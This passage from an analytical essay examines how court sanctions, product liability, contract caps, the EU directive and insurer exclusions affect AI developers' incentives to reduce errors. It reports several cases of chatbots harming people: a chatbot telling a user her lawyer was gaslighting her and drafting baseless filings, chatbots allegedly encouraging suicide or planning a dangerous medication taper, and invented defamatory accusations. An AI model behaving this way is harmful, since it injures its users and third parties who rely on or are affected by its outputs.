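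Fabricated citations can also harm clients. *Would you hire the lawyer who just got sanctioned for using AI?* (Smyth, 2026) describes an Alabama family that lost its appeal in a trust dispute because its lawyer had cited cases that did not exist. Such a client might sue the lawyer for malpractice. Malpractice policies typically exclude court fines but cover claims by clients, so insurers have a reason to ask law firms how they use AI. Insurers would struggle to verify the answers, as they do in cyber insurance.

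Thomson Reuters' *How consumer AI tools create hidden malpractice risks for law firms* uses the fear of malpractice claims to criticise general chatbots. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw and sells an alternative to those chatbots, so its warning is evidence of how legal AI tools are marketed and only weak evidence of what malpractice insurers charge or require.

Smyth also has a commercial interest, as general counsel of Westlaw's rival LexisNexis. She argues that a general chatbot cannot verify that a case exists or remains good law, and that more training will not fix this, whereas specialised tools draw on databases that lawyers already trust. Alexi, a smaller company, opened a Business Wire press release promoting its accuracy with a 250% increase in hallucination cases. Vendors evidently believe that sanctions have made lawyers willing to pay for reliability.

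ComplexDiscovery expects law firms' purchasing committees to treat a tool's hallucination rate as a measurable legal risk. These committees could influence developers, since a large firm may buy a tool for thousands of lawyers. But half the firms in Pfefferkorn's study were solo practices, so the lawyers whom courts punish most often are also the ones with the least power to demand anything from a developer.

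### Whether the tools got better

In 2024, researchers at Stanford tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Legal publishers had promised tools that would "avoid" hallucinations or provide "hallucination-free" citations, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, while general models in an earlier study had done so at least 58% of the time. Retrieval seemed to help a great deal, though far less than the advertising implied. The advertising also included no promise to pay a lawyer's fine if the tools made an error.

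A newer test found no such gap. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI's *VLAIR* report compared ChatGPT with three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 questions about American law. An answer counted as accurate only if it was correct and contained no errors. According to a summary published by Xira, ChatGPT scored 80%, the legal products between 79% and 81%, and lawyers working without AI 71%. These results suggest that lawyers who paid extra for a specialised product did not get noticeably more accurate answers. They may have got better sources, since Alexi's product was 8% more likely than ChatGPT to cite valid primary law, according to Alexi's press release. The results do not show how much legal tools had improved since Stanford's tests, because the questions and scoring were different.

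The best-known vendors are missing from these results. At least one major vendor took the test and then kept its scores private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Lawyers who fear sanctions may then pay for a reassuring brand because, like the buyers in Shavell's example, they cannot tell careful sellers from careless ones.

There is less sign of an effect on general models. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. More than two years of bad publicity about ChatGPT's invented citations had therefore not produced steady progress on the problem. The comparison does not cover the much stronger models of 2026. If those invent fewer cases, general technical progress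 would be at least as likely an explanation as pressure from the courts, because lawyers are a small share of ChatGPT's users.

Sanctions have more clearly encouraged products that catch errors after a model has made them. Charlotin used his database to develop PelAIkan, an automated reference checker. Liu and colleagues tested five AI models at this job on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with errors inserted. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5, found 84.4% of the errors when it could look things up over several steps. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were correct, was only 55.0%. If both figures cover the same excerpts, about six in ten of its alarms were false. GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, and all five models did poorly on the subtler kinds of error.

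A checker that confirms only whether a case exists is much simpler to build, but it would have found nothing wrong in Farris. It would also have missed most of the problems in Noland, where 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated, although most of the cases were real.

### Checking as the cheaper answer

For any one lawyer, looking up the cases costs much less than a better model would. Checking a brief's 30 citations for invented cases takes half an hour at a minute each, or $150 of the lawyer's time in the earlier example. If lawyers filed a million AI-assisted briefs a year, the same check would cost them $150 million in total, and reading every case for ten minutes would cost $1.5 billion. A developer that made checking unnecessary could in principle charge lawyers much of what they would save.

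The courts largely prevent sanctions from creating demand for more accurate AI. If a lawyer must personally read every case whatever the tool, a more accurate model saves only the time spent replacing bad citations. The American Bar Association's 2024 guidance instead lets the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task, which would give lawyers a reason to pay for a tool with a proven low error rate. But the Sixth Circuit warned in Farris that the risk of bad citations remains even with tools from trusted legal publishers.

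New rules are also aimed at lawyers. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and Texas has proposed that signing a filing should count as a promise that its citations are not fabricated. In May 2026 a federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course on AI and to create "clear procedures" at her firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). These measures may well make briefs more accurate without any change in the model that drafts them.

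People without lawyers account for 59% of the American entries in Charlotin's database. Unlike lawyers, they have no licence to lose, and many cannot search a commercial legal database or recognise a misused precedent. They also tend to rely on free or cheap chatbots. A better model would help them far more than another duty to check citations, but they are unlikely to pay much for one. Much of the cost of their mistakes falls on the opponent who has to answer the filing.

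### Suing the developer

One such opponent, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, has sued OpenAI. The insurer had settled a disability claim with Graciela Dela Torre in January 2024. She later asked her lawyer to reopen the case, and he replied that she had signed away the right. According to the complaint, described in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was "gaslighting" her. ChatGPT answered that he was, and she fired him. She then used ChatGPT to prepare 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements, and later to bring a new lawsuit. Kalish reports that one of the citations was fabricated.

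Nippon says it spent about $300,000 on lawyers to respond. In March 2026 it sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago for $10.3 million, about 70 times the $145,000 in penalties that ComplexDiscovery counted for that quarter. It accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the courts and practising law without a licence. OpenAI asked the judge in May to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). OpenAI also argues that a program that predicts words cannot have the knowledge or intent that Nippon's other claims require. Nippon replies that the relevant intent is OpenAI's, because OpenAI trained the model and allegedly knew about the conversations from monitoring users' chats. The case was still pending in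 October 2026.

Nippon may have made its case harder than necessary. Illinois law has barred corporations from providing legal services since 1917, but Kalish points out that Nippon relied on an older law, written for unlicensed individuals.

A victory for Nippon would make developers pay for a kind of harm that now falls on third parties, but it might not make models more accurate. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026) treats the case as a dispute about product design rather than hallucination, because ChatGPT moved from giving legal information to acting as Dela Torre's lawyer. Almost all of Nippon's costs came from filings that had no legal purpose, and those costs would have been much the same if every citation had been real. A ban on unlicensed practice also applies whether or not the advice is correct. OpenAI could reduce its exposure by making ChatGPT refuse to draft court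 papers. It would lose some users but would not need a model that makes fewer mistakes.

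## Whether product liability law asks for more safety than customers expect

Judges who punish invented citations fine the lawyer, not the AI's developer. An injured person can bring a product liability claim directly against the company that made the product, even without having bought anything from it. How much safety the company owes depends on the test a court uses to decide whether its product was defective. American courts use two main tests.

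### Two tests for one wrong answer

In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. Suppose a jury had to decide whether ChatGPT was a defective product.

Under the consumer-expectations test, jurors would decide, mainly from their own experience, whether ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents could argue that nobody expects a homework helper to plan a dangerous withdrawal from medicine without sending the patient to a doctor. OpenAI could reply that everybody knows chatbots make mistakes, and that ChatGPT displays a warning about them.

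Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have avoided the harm at acceptable cost. Suppose ten million people a year ask a chatbot about changing the dose of a dangerous medicine, and 100 of them suffer harm worth $1 million each. The developer could check these answers against a drug reference and refer risky cases to a doctor. This would cost $5 million to run and cost users another $15 million in delays and unhelpful refusals, but it would prevent 60 injuries, or $60 million in harm. A chatbot without the check would therefore be defective, even if every user knew the risk. The test would not require a second check that cost $20 million and prevented only $5 million in harm from five more injuries.

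The two tests also differ in the model from the first section, though neither requires an error rate near zero. A firm at the market error rate of 1% owes nothing under the consumer-expectations test if the public has grown used to that rate, so the law adds no pressure to reduce errors. A court weighing costs against benefits would require an error rate of about 0.33% if each error does $8 of harm that the firm would otherwise ignore.

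States apply different tests. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that in 1998 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many judges follow, adopted the risk-utility test for design defects, which is closer to negligence than to strict liability. Florida's Supreme Court declined to follow the Institute in 2015 and kept the consumer-expectations test. In California an injured person can win under either test. Once they show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Low public expectations therefore protect a developer much less in California, where most of the private suits against OpenAI are.

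### Garcia and the line between design and ideas

The best-known American ruling on whether a chatbot is a product concerns Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after using the app for less than a year. She sued Google and the app's maker, Character Technologies. The defendants argued that product liability law did not apply because software is a service.

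In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) lists the alleged defects: the characters imitated human mannerisms, and the app did not confirm users' ages, let them exclude indecent content, or provide a way to report problems.

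The judge also let Garcia sue Google as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that Google had helped build its models into the app. A developer can therefore face a claim over a product that another company sells. But the ruling may not apply to a developer that only sells access to a model, because Google's alleged role went well beyond that.

Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling settled. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, read it as deciding that the app was a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. The judge decided only whether the complaint, if true, could support a claim. She refused to let the companies appeal immediately, and in January 2026 they agreed to settle this case and similar ones in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to JURIST's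 *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. No jury or appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

Her distinction between design and ideas matters for ordinary errors, because a false statement looks more like an idea than a design. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a published guide ate poisonous wild mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the information in a book is not a product, so the publisher was not strictly liable. Other courts, however, had treated aeronautical charts as products after pilots relied on them and crashed. The judges in *Winter* agreed that a chart is like a compass, and suggested that software that fails to give the result it was designed for might also be a product. A court could therefore treat a wrong dose from a chatbot either as information, like the text of the mushroom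 guide, or as a product defect, like an error in a chart.

Lawyers for injured people mostly avoid the problem. They focus their complaints on guardrails, default settings, marketing and how a system hands users over to human help, so that the case looks like a dispute about a defective product, according to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026). A developer that reads these complaints learns that it needs age checks and referrals to a crisis line, but it learns much less about how often its model may get a fact wrong.

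### The suits against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. They argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). This test can be demanding here because even people who may expect a chatbot to get a date wrong do not expect it to encourage a child to die. Among other defences, OpenAI argued that the boy had broken its terms of use, according to the family's lawyer, quoted in ThePrint.

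In February 2026 a California court brought twelve cases against OpenAI under one judge, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI maintains, a service. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate wrongful death case against OpenAI, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

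Even if OpenAI persuades courts that ChatGPT is not a product, it could still lose the cases, because negligence law also covers services. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes both strict liability and negligence claims over the same design and lack of warnings. The closest precedent from a trial concerns social media. According to McWaters and Stubblefield, a California judge ruled in 2023 that social media platforms are not products but allowed negligence claims against them. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed their platforms and harmed a young woman. A Los Angeles judge has since refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

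Developers also have reasons to settle before anyone decides what counts as a product. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, note that a company may win on the law only after it has handed over internal tests and risk assessments and suffered reputational damage. These risks raise qL in the earlier formula, even for claims that would fail at trial. But they raise it most for the failures that would look worst to a jury, which do not include errors such as a wrong date.

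Google is defending a similar case, in which a father blames its Gemini chatbot for his son's suicide. *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Google argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability claims. Google had earlier told the public in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that "AI models are not perfect". If a company repeats this often enough, it may lower the standard it has to meet under a consumer-expectations test.

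State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Its ten claims include negligence, strict liability and deceptive trade practices, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children.

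These suits do partly concern accuracy. The eight states also accuse OpenAI of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", and cite bad tax advice and dangerous medical advice as examples of harm. Florida says the company played down dangerous errors, according to WUSF's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks* (2026). The sums could be large, since the same approach won $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). That is about 6,500 times the total fines for false citations that ComplexDiscovery counted in the first quarter of 2026.

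A company can answer a charge of deception by changing what it says. If OpenAI stopped describing ChatGPT as reliable and made its warnings more prominent, it would address much of the complaint about accuracy without preventing any errors. The states' claims about harm to children are harder to answer this way, because a warning does little to protect a distressed 14-year-old.

A few private suits, including the epilepsy case, are directly about wrong answers. In another, a Florida pastor says that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. If such claims succeed, developers will have to pay for some factual errors, and will have the most reason to improve medical answers or refuse to give them.

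### What the companies changed

A few weeks before the Raine family sued, OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break. After the suit, it announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT, and alerts for parents when a teenager seems to be in distress. In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards. Character.AI added parental controls and then banned users under 18 from open-ended chat. These measures don't make chatbots more accurate for adults who ask about subjects such as tax.

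One change did concern how often a model fails. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an update had cut unsatisfactory replies in conversations about mental health by 65% to 80%. This gain in reliability affected only a small share of conversations. OpenAI said the same month that about 1.2 million of its 800 million users, or 0.15%, discussed suicide with ChatGPT each week. The other users would have had little reason to pay for the improvement.

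Product liability has probably pushed protection for vulnerable users beyond what the average customer would buy. Companies also faced pressure from wide newspaper coverage of the deaths and from a law on companion chatbots that California passed in October 2025. A company worried about its reputation with parents might have made many of the same changes even without the risk of damages. Still, the timing fits the lawsuits better than it fits customer demand, since ChatGPT had been popular with teenagers for more than two years before it had parental controls.

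### False statements and warnings

When a false statement harms someone's finances or reputation rather than their health, other areas of law apply. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded him 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

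The chatbot had linked to a page that stated the policy correctly, but the tribunal did not accept this as a defence, since a customer has no reason to think that one part of an airline's website is more accurate than another. Air Canada had also suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, a suggestion the tribunal called remarkable. The airline paid as the deployer, and nobody asked who had built the software. The case shows who is responsible for a chatbot's mistakes, but the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it provides no evidence about the error rates of modern models.

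An award of that size gives an airline little reason to buy a better model. It would be cheaper to have the chatbot link to the fare rules instead of explaining them. If thousands of passengers received the same wrong answer, the total could justify a fix, but most of them would have to notice the error and file a claim, and few people do that for a few hundred dollars.

Warnings worked much better for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it replied that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The lawsuit did not mention him. The journalist found out within about an hour and a half that the claim was false and never published it. Walters sued for defamation.

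The judge ruled for OpenAI before trial, for several independent reasons. ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could be wrong, so he could not reasonably have taken its answer as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, since it had worked to reduce errors and he offered no evidence of what a more careful developer would have done. The judge reasoned that making OpenAI pay merely because its model could produce false statements would amount to strict liability. Walters had also suffered no loss.

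The case does not establish that a warning always protects a developer. The claim would have been stronger if a reader had believed the accusation and repeated it, or if the victim had lost work. In July 2026 a court refused to dismiss Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The two decisions do not directly conflict, because the Starbuck ruling came at an early stage, while the Georgia judge had already seen the evidence.

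Even a successful threat may produce only a narrow fix. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had said he went to prison for bribery, when he had actually reported the crime. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write his name or the names of several other people who had complained. OpenAI had apparently installed a filter for a handful of names, which protected Hood but did not make ChatGPT any less likely to invent a crime for anyone else.

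Disclaimers are most useful to a developer when liability depends on whether someone reasonably believed a statement. A disclaimer costs almost nothing and lowers the chance that an error leads to a payout, so developers can use one instead of spending more on accuracy. Disclaimers are less useful when someone gets hurt, because under the American Law Institute's 1998 rules a warning is generally no substitute for a safer design that the maker could reasonably have adopted. They also do nothing for strangers who never saw them, such as the owners of the solar company that Google's search summaries allegedly defamed.

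### What contracts take away

Most ordinary errors cost money without injuring anyone. American courts generally do not allow product liability claims for purely financial losses, so a business that loses money because of a model's mistake has to rely on its contract with the developer. Hyperdimensional notes that courts stopped enforcing many disclaimers for physical products in the 20th century but still let software companies offer their products "as is".

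AI companies usually limit their liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. OpenAI's business terms have used this limit, and its consumer terms have capped liability at the same amount or $100, whichever is greater. A company that paid OpenAI $100,000 a year and lost $2 million because of one wrong answer could recover at most 5% of its loss, and only if it could show that OpenAI had broken the contract.

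Liability caps weaken a firm's incentive to reduce errors even when claims are rare. In the earlier example, each error had an expected payout of $8. Suppose this reflects a 1 in 1,000 chance of an $8,000 claim, and that liability is capped at the $1,200 each customer pays per year. The cap lowers the expected payout to $1.20. With $1 of lost business, an error now costs the firm $2.20 instead of $9, and its best error rate rises from a third of the market level to about two thirds.

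Developers accept some risks without a cap. In 2023, Microsoft and others promised customers indemnities for copyright claims, meaning they would pay for such claims that others bring against the customer. These promises do not cover claims that an answer was wrong. Developers' terms also often require a business to reimburse the developer if outsiders sue over an application the business built on the model. The deployer then bears the loss, although it can only check the model's answers and cannot retrain it.

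A customer that wants more reliability can negotiate for it. Hyperdimensional proposes that AI systems negotiate a contract for each commercial use, with generous cover for low-risk tasks and stricter terms for a hospital than for a florist. Developers that accepted such contracts would get protection from other lawsuits. Competition over these terms could reward developers whose systems make fewer errors, because they could promise more for the same price. But few small businesses have the bargaining power to get such terms today. An injured outsider also has no say in a contract between two other parties, even if it promises to compensate outsiders.

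### The European rule

The European Union will soon make it easier to sue software companies. Directive 2024/2853, which replaces product liability rules from 1985, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, so European courts will not have to repeat the American argument over whether software is a product or a service. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

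Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer-expectations test, but "entitled" means that a court asks what the public may rightly demand, so a developer cannot lower the standard simply by getting everyone used to its mistakes. The court also considers the needs of the product's intended users and the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. It may not call a product defective merely because a better one exists, so a new model that made half as many errors would not by itself make older models defective.

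A developer must also plan for foreseeable misuse, which in the directive's preamble includes a machine operator losing concentration and the predictable behavior of children. OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine broke its terms would probably be weaker under this rule, because a company can easily foresee that teenagers will ignore terms of use. Under the preamble, a company also cannot escape liability by listing every possible side effect. A banner warning that a chatbot can make mistakes should not excuse a dangerous medical answer that the developer could have prevented.

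Evidence is often the hardest part of a case against an AI company because the company holds the test results and logs. Once an injured person presents a plausible case, a European court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence while protecting trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective. The court will also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

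These rules could change what developers record. Sceptics, drawing on cyber insurance, feared that lawyers would discourage companies from writing down their faults. In Europe, a developer that kept no logs would have nothing to disclose, but it would also have little evidence to rebut a presumption against it.

A company can still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. It can also escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. That second defence fails if the company still controls the software and the defect comes from an update or from its failure to provide a safety update. Most chatbot developers control their models for as long as people use them. Contracts cannot limit what a company owes an injured person under the directive, so capping liability at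 twelve months of fees would have no effect on these claims.

The directive covers only some kinds of damage. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless they used it only for work, and loss or corruption of data that they did not use for work at all. They cannot claim for purely financial loss or damage to their reputation, and companies cannot claim at all. The families in the chatbot suicide cases could therefore have claimed under the directive, but the lawyer could not have claimed over the invented citation, nor Moffatt over his air fare, nor Walters over his reputation.

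In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that a company's carelessness caused an AI system's harmful output, including in some cases that the product rules leave out. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims for financial loss therefore depend on each country's own law. For ordinary errors that only cost money, European law will add little more pressure than American law does.

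### Whether product liability adds to market pressure

The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell doubt that product liability makes most products much safer. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), they argued that a company that sells a dangerous product will lose customers anyway, and that regulators already control the safety of many products. They cited studies of widely sold products, including cars and small aircraft, that found little sign that lawsuits further improved safety. They also estimated that moving a dollar to a victim costs more than a dollar in legal expenses.

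Part of this argument applies to chatbots. They are among the most widely used products in the world, and the press reports their failures within hours. If a model gets worse at coding, programmers notice and switch to a rival, so a lawsuit over that kind of error would add cost with little benefit.

The argument is weaker for rare injuries. A parent cannot see how often a chatbot encourages suicide, and a company that halves the rate cannot easily prove this to buyers. People who are harmed by an AI system but are not its customers cannot respond by switching to a competitor. Polinsky and Shavell also counted on regulators, but no US agency approves chatbots the way agencies approve drugs and aircraft.

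John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that studies of a few products could not support such a broad conclusion. They also argued that the law has value even if it doesn't reduce accident rates, because it lets injured people hold a company to account. Market pressure may also depend partly on lawsuits. For example, the public learned what ChatGPT had written to Adam Raine because his parents put it in their complaint.

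Studies suggest that the effect of liability depends on its size and on who can prevent the accident. Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared American manufacturers and found that firms with higher liability costs spent more on product research and development, but that firms with very high costs spent less. This pattern fits the idea that moderate liability encourages improvement while extreme liability drives companies out of the market, although research spending is not the same as safety.

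Helland and Tabarrok (2012) studied a 1994 law that ended manufacturers' liability for most small aircraft once they were 18 years old. Accidents became less likely after an aircraft passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer. The study cannot show whether liability improves new designs, because the manufacturer had finished these aircraft long before. But it suggests that if AI developers had to pay for every wrong answer, some users would stop checking the answers. A lawyer can look up a case in a minute, so if lawyers stopped checking for invented citations, that could cancel part of the gain from a better model.

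Liability can also lead a supplier to leave a market. Around 1990, injured patients sued the companies that had supplied materials for defective jaw implants, and large suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. Galasso and Luo (2022) found that patents for new implants then fell sharply compared with patents for other medical devices, while the suppliers' research on materials hardly changed. Likewise, an AI developer in Google's position in the Garcia case may find it cheaper to refuse to supply companion app makers than to build a model that is safe for a lonely teenager.

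## Whether insurers reward reliable AI systems or decline to cover them

Insurers can also leave a market. During 2026, many American insurers got permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, while a few specialists sold policies that cover AI mistakes and sometimes require tests first. Both moves change who pays for an AI system's mistakes, but only an insurer that covers those mistakes has a reason to find out how often they happen.

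### Cover that nobody priced

Many businesses have insurance for AI mistakes without having asked for it. A consultant's professional liability policy, for example, may cover bad advice without specifying whether a person or a chatbot produced it. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) uses the term "silent AI" for risks that a policy neither explicitly covers nor excludes. Customers pay nothing extra for this cover because insurers never priced it.

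*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was silent. AIUC, Trout's employer, published the report in July. Its co-authors included researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, though only Trout necessarily endorses all of it. Rosanes notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that some people in the industry wonder whether the warnings are overstated, because AIUC would gain from the growth of specialist AI cover.

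According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Lockton Re concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model or price AI risks. A 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in the London insurance market found that insurers often did not know whether a customer used AI and collected little information about it. Yet nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters surveyed believed that their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

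Silent cover is the worst kind of insurance for reliability because, like the flat premium in the earlier model, it lets errors return to the market level.

AI has become more reliable anyway. By AIUC's own calculation, an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while AI use grew about 350% a year, so incidents per use fell by about 80% over the period. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are noisy and that the index combines very different kinds of incident. But if the trend is roughly right, most of this improvement happened while insurers were taking no notice.

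### The option to exclude

Most American general liability insurers build their policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office, which belongs to the data company Verisk. Since January 2026 it has offered three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of them:

| Form | Part of the policy | Harm it excludes if generative AI caused it |
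|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation, so the first two forms would remove cover for a company whose chatbot falsely accused a stranger of a crime. The definition of generative AI is wide. Lyons (2026) writes in *Arising Out of AI?* that CG 40 47 applies to any learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text, images and code. Lyons expects insurers and customers to dispute what "arising out of" such a system means.

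These forms affect fewer ordinary errors than their titles suggest, because general liability insurance mostly covers injuries, damaged property and wrongs such as defamation. A client who loses a case because of an invented citation, or loses money because of bad tax advice, would normally claim against the adviser's professional liability policy, which the three forms do not change.

The insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed a much broader exclusion, which would apply to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that incorporate it. An insurer could then refuse to defend a customer merely because the person suing had mentioned AI. A well-advised claimant who wanted the insurer to pay would leave AI out of the complaint, and a business would have a reason not to record where it used AI, so the exclusion could leave less evidence of which systems fail.

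In April 2026, The Information reported that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. An insurer with permission may still sell policies without the exclusion. AIG, for instance, obtained the option and said it had no current plans to use it. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Jergler in July that insurers would probably use the exclusions, but that nobody would know how widely until customers started renewing their policies.

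Some insurers have gone further in other kinds of policy. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, by the law firm Fenwick, reports that several have added "absolute" AI exclusions to policies that cover company directors or claims by employees. The broker Willis found that between January 2025 and January 2026, insurers went from not mentioning AI in professional liability policies to either explicitly covering it or adding absolute exclusions. Cyber policies have changed least, and some insurers have confirmed that theirs cover fraud committed with AI. Other insurers still cover AI losses, but only up to a small fraction of the policy's usual limit.

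CSIS illustrates insurers' retreat from AI with a chart of 14 AI risks and eight kinds of policy, in which about 80% of the combinations are excluded. The chart is weak evidence of a retreat because it is adapted from work that the broker Aon published in 2023, before the new exclusions existed, and because many of the gaps are between largely unrelated risks and policies, such as patent disputes and employment insurance.

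Insurers may exclude AI agents next. In July 2026 the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for them. Some existing cyber and technology policies are already open to dispute because they cover the acts of a "user". If that word means an employee or contractor, a policy with no mention of AI may still not cover an agent that deletes a customer's database by itself.

### What makes AI hard to insure

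Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that the actuary Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. The criteria include whether losses happen at random, how large and frequent they are, and whether customers can afford the premium. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied them to generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, written for the Geneva Association, whose members are insurance chief executives. In their judgment, the main problems were that the largest possible loss and the average loss were too big, and that insurers knew too little about their customers' systems.

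The study describes its ratings as subjective, and they apply to generative AI as a whole. This breadth matters most for the rating of average loss. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. An insurer cannot work out a useful average from losses this different, but it could avoid losses like Anthropic's by covering only airline chatbots.

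Narrowing the cover does less to make up for the insurer's lack of knowledge. Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine, who contributed to the study, points out that a general-purpose model can respond to almost any question even when a business uses it for one specialised job. An insurer therefore cannot list everything that might go wrong. The model may also change during the policy period, so the insurer has to decide which version to assess.

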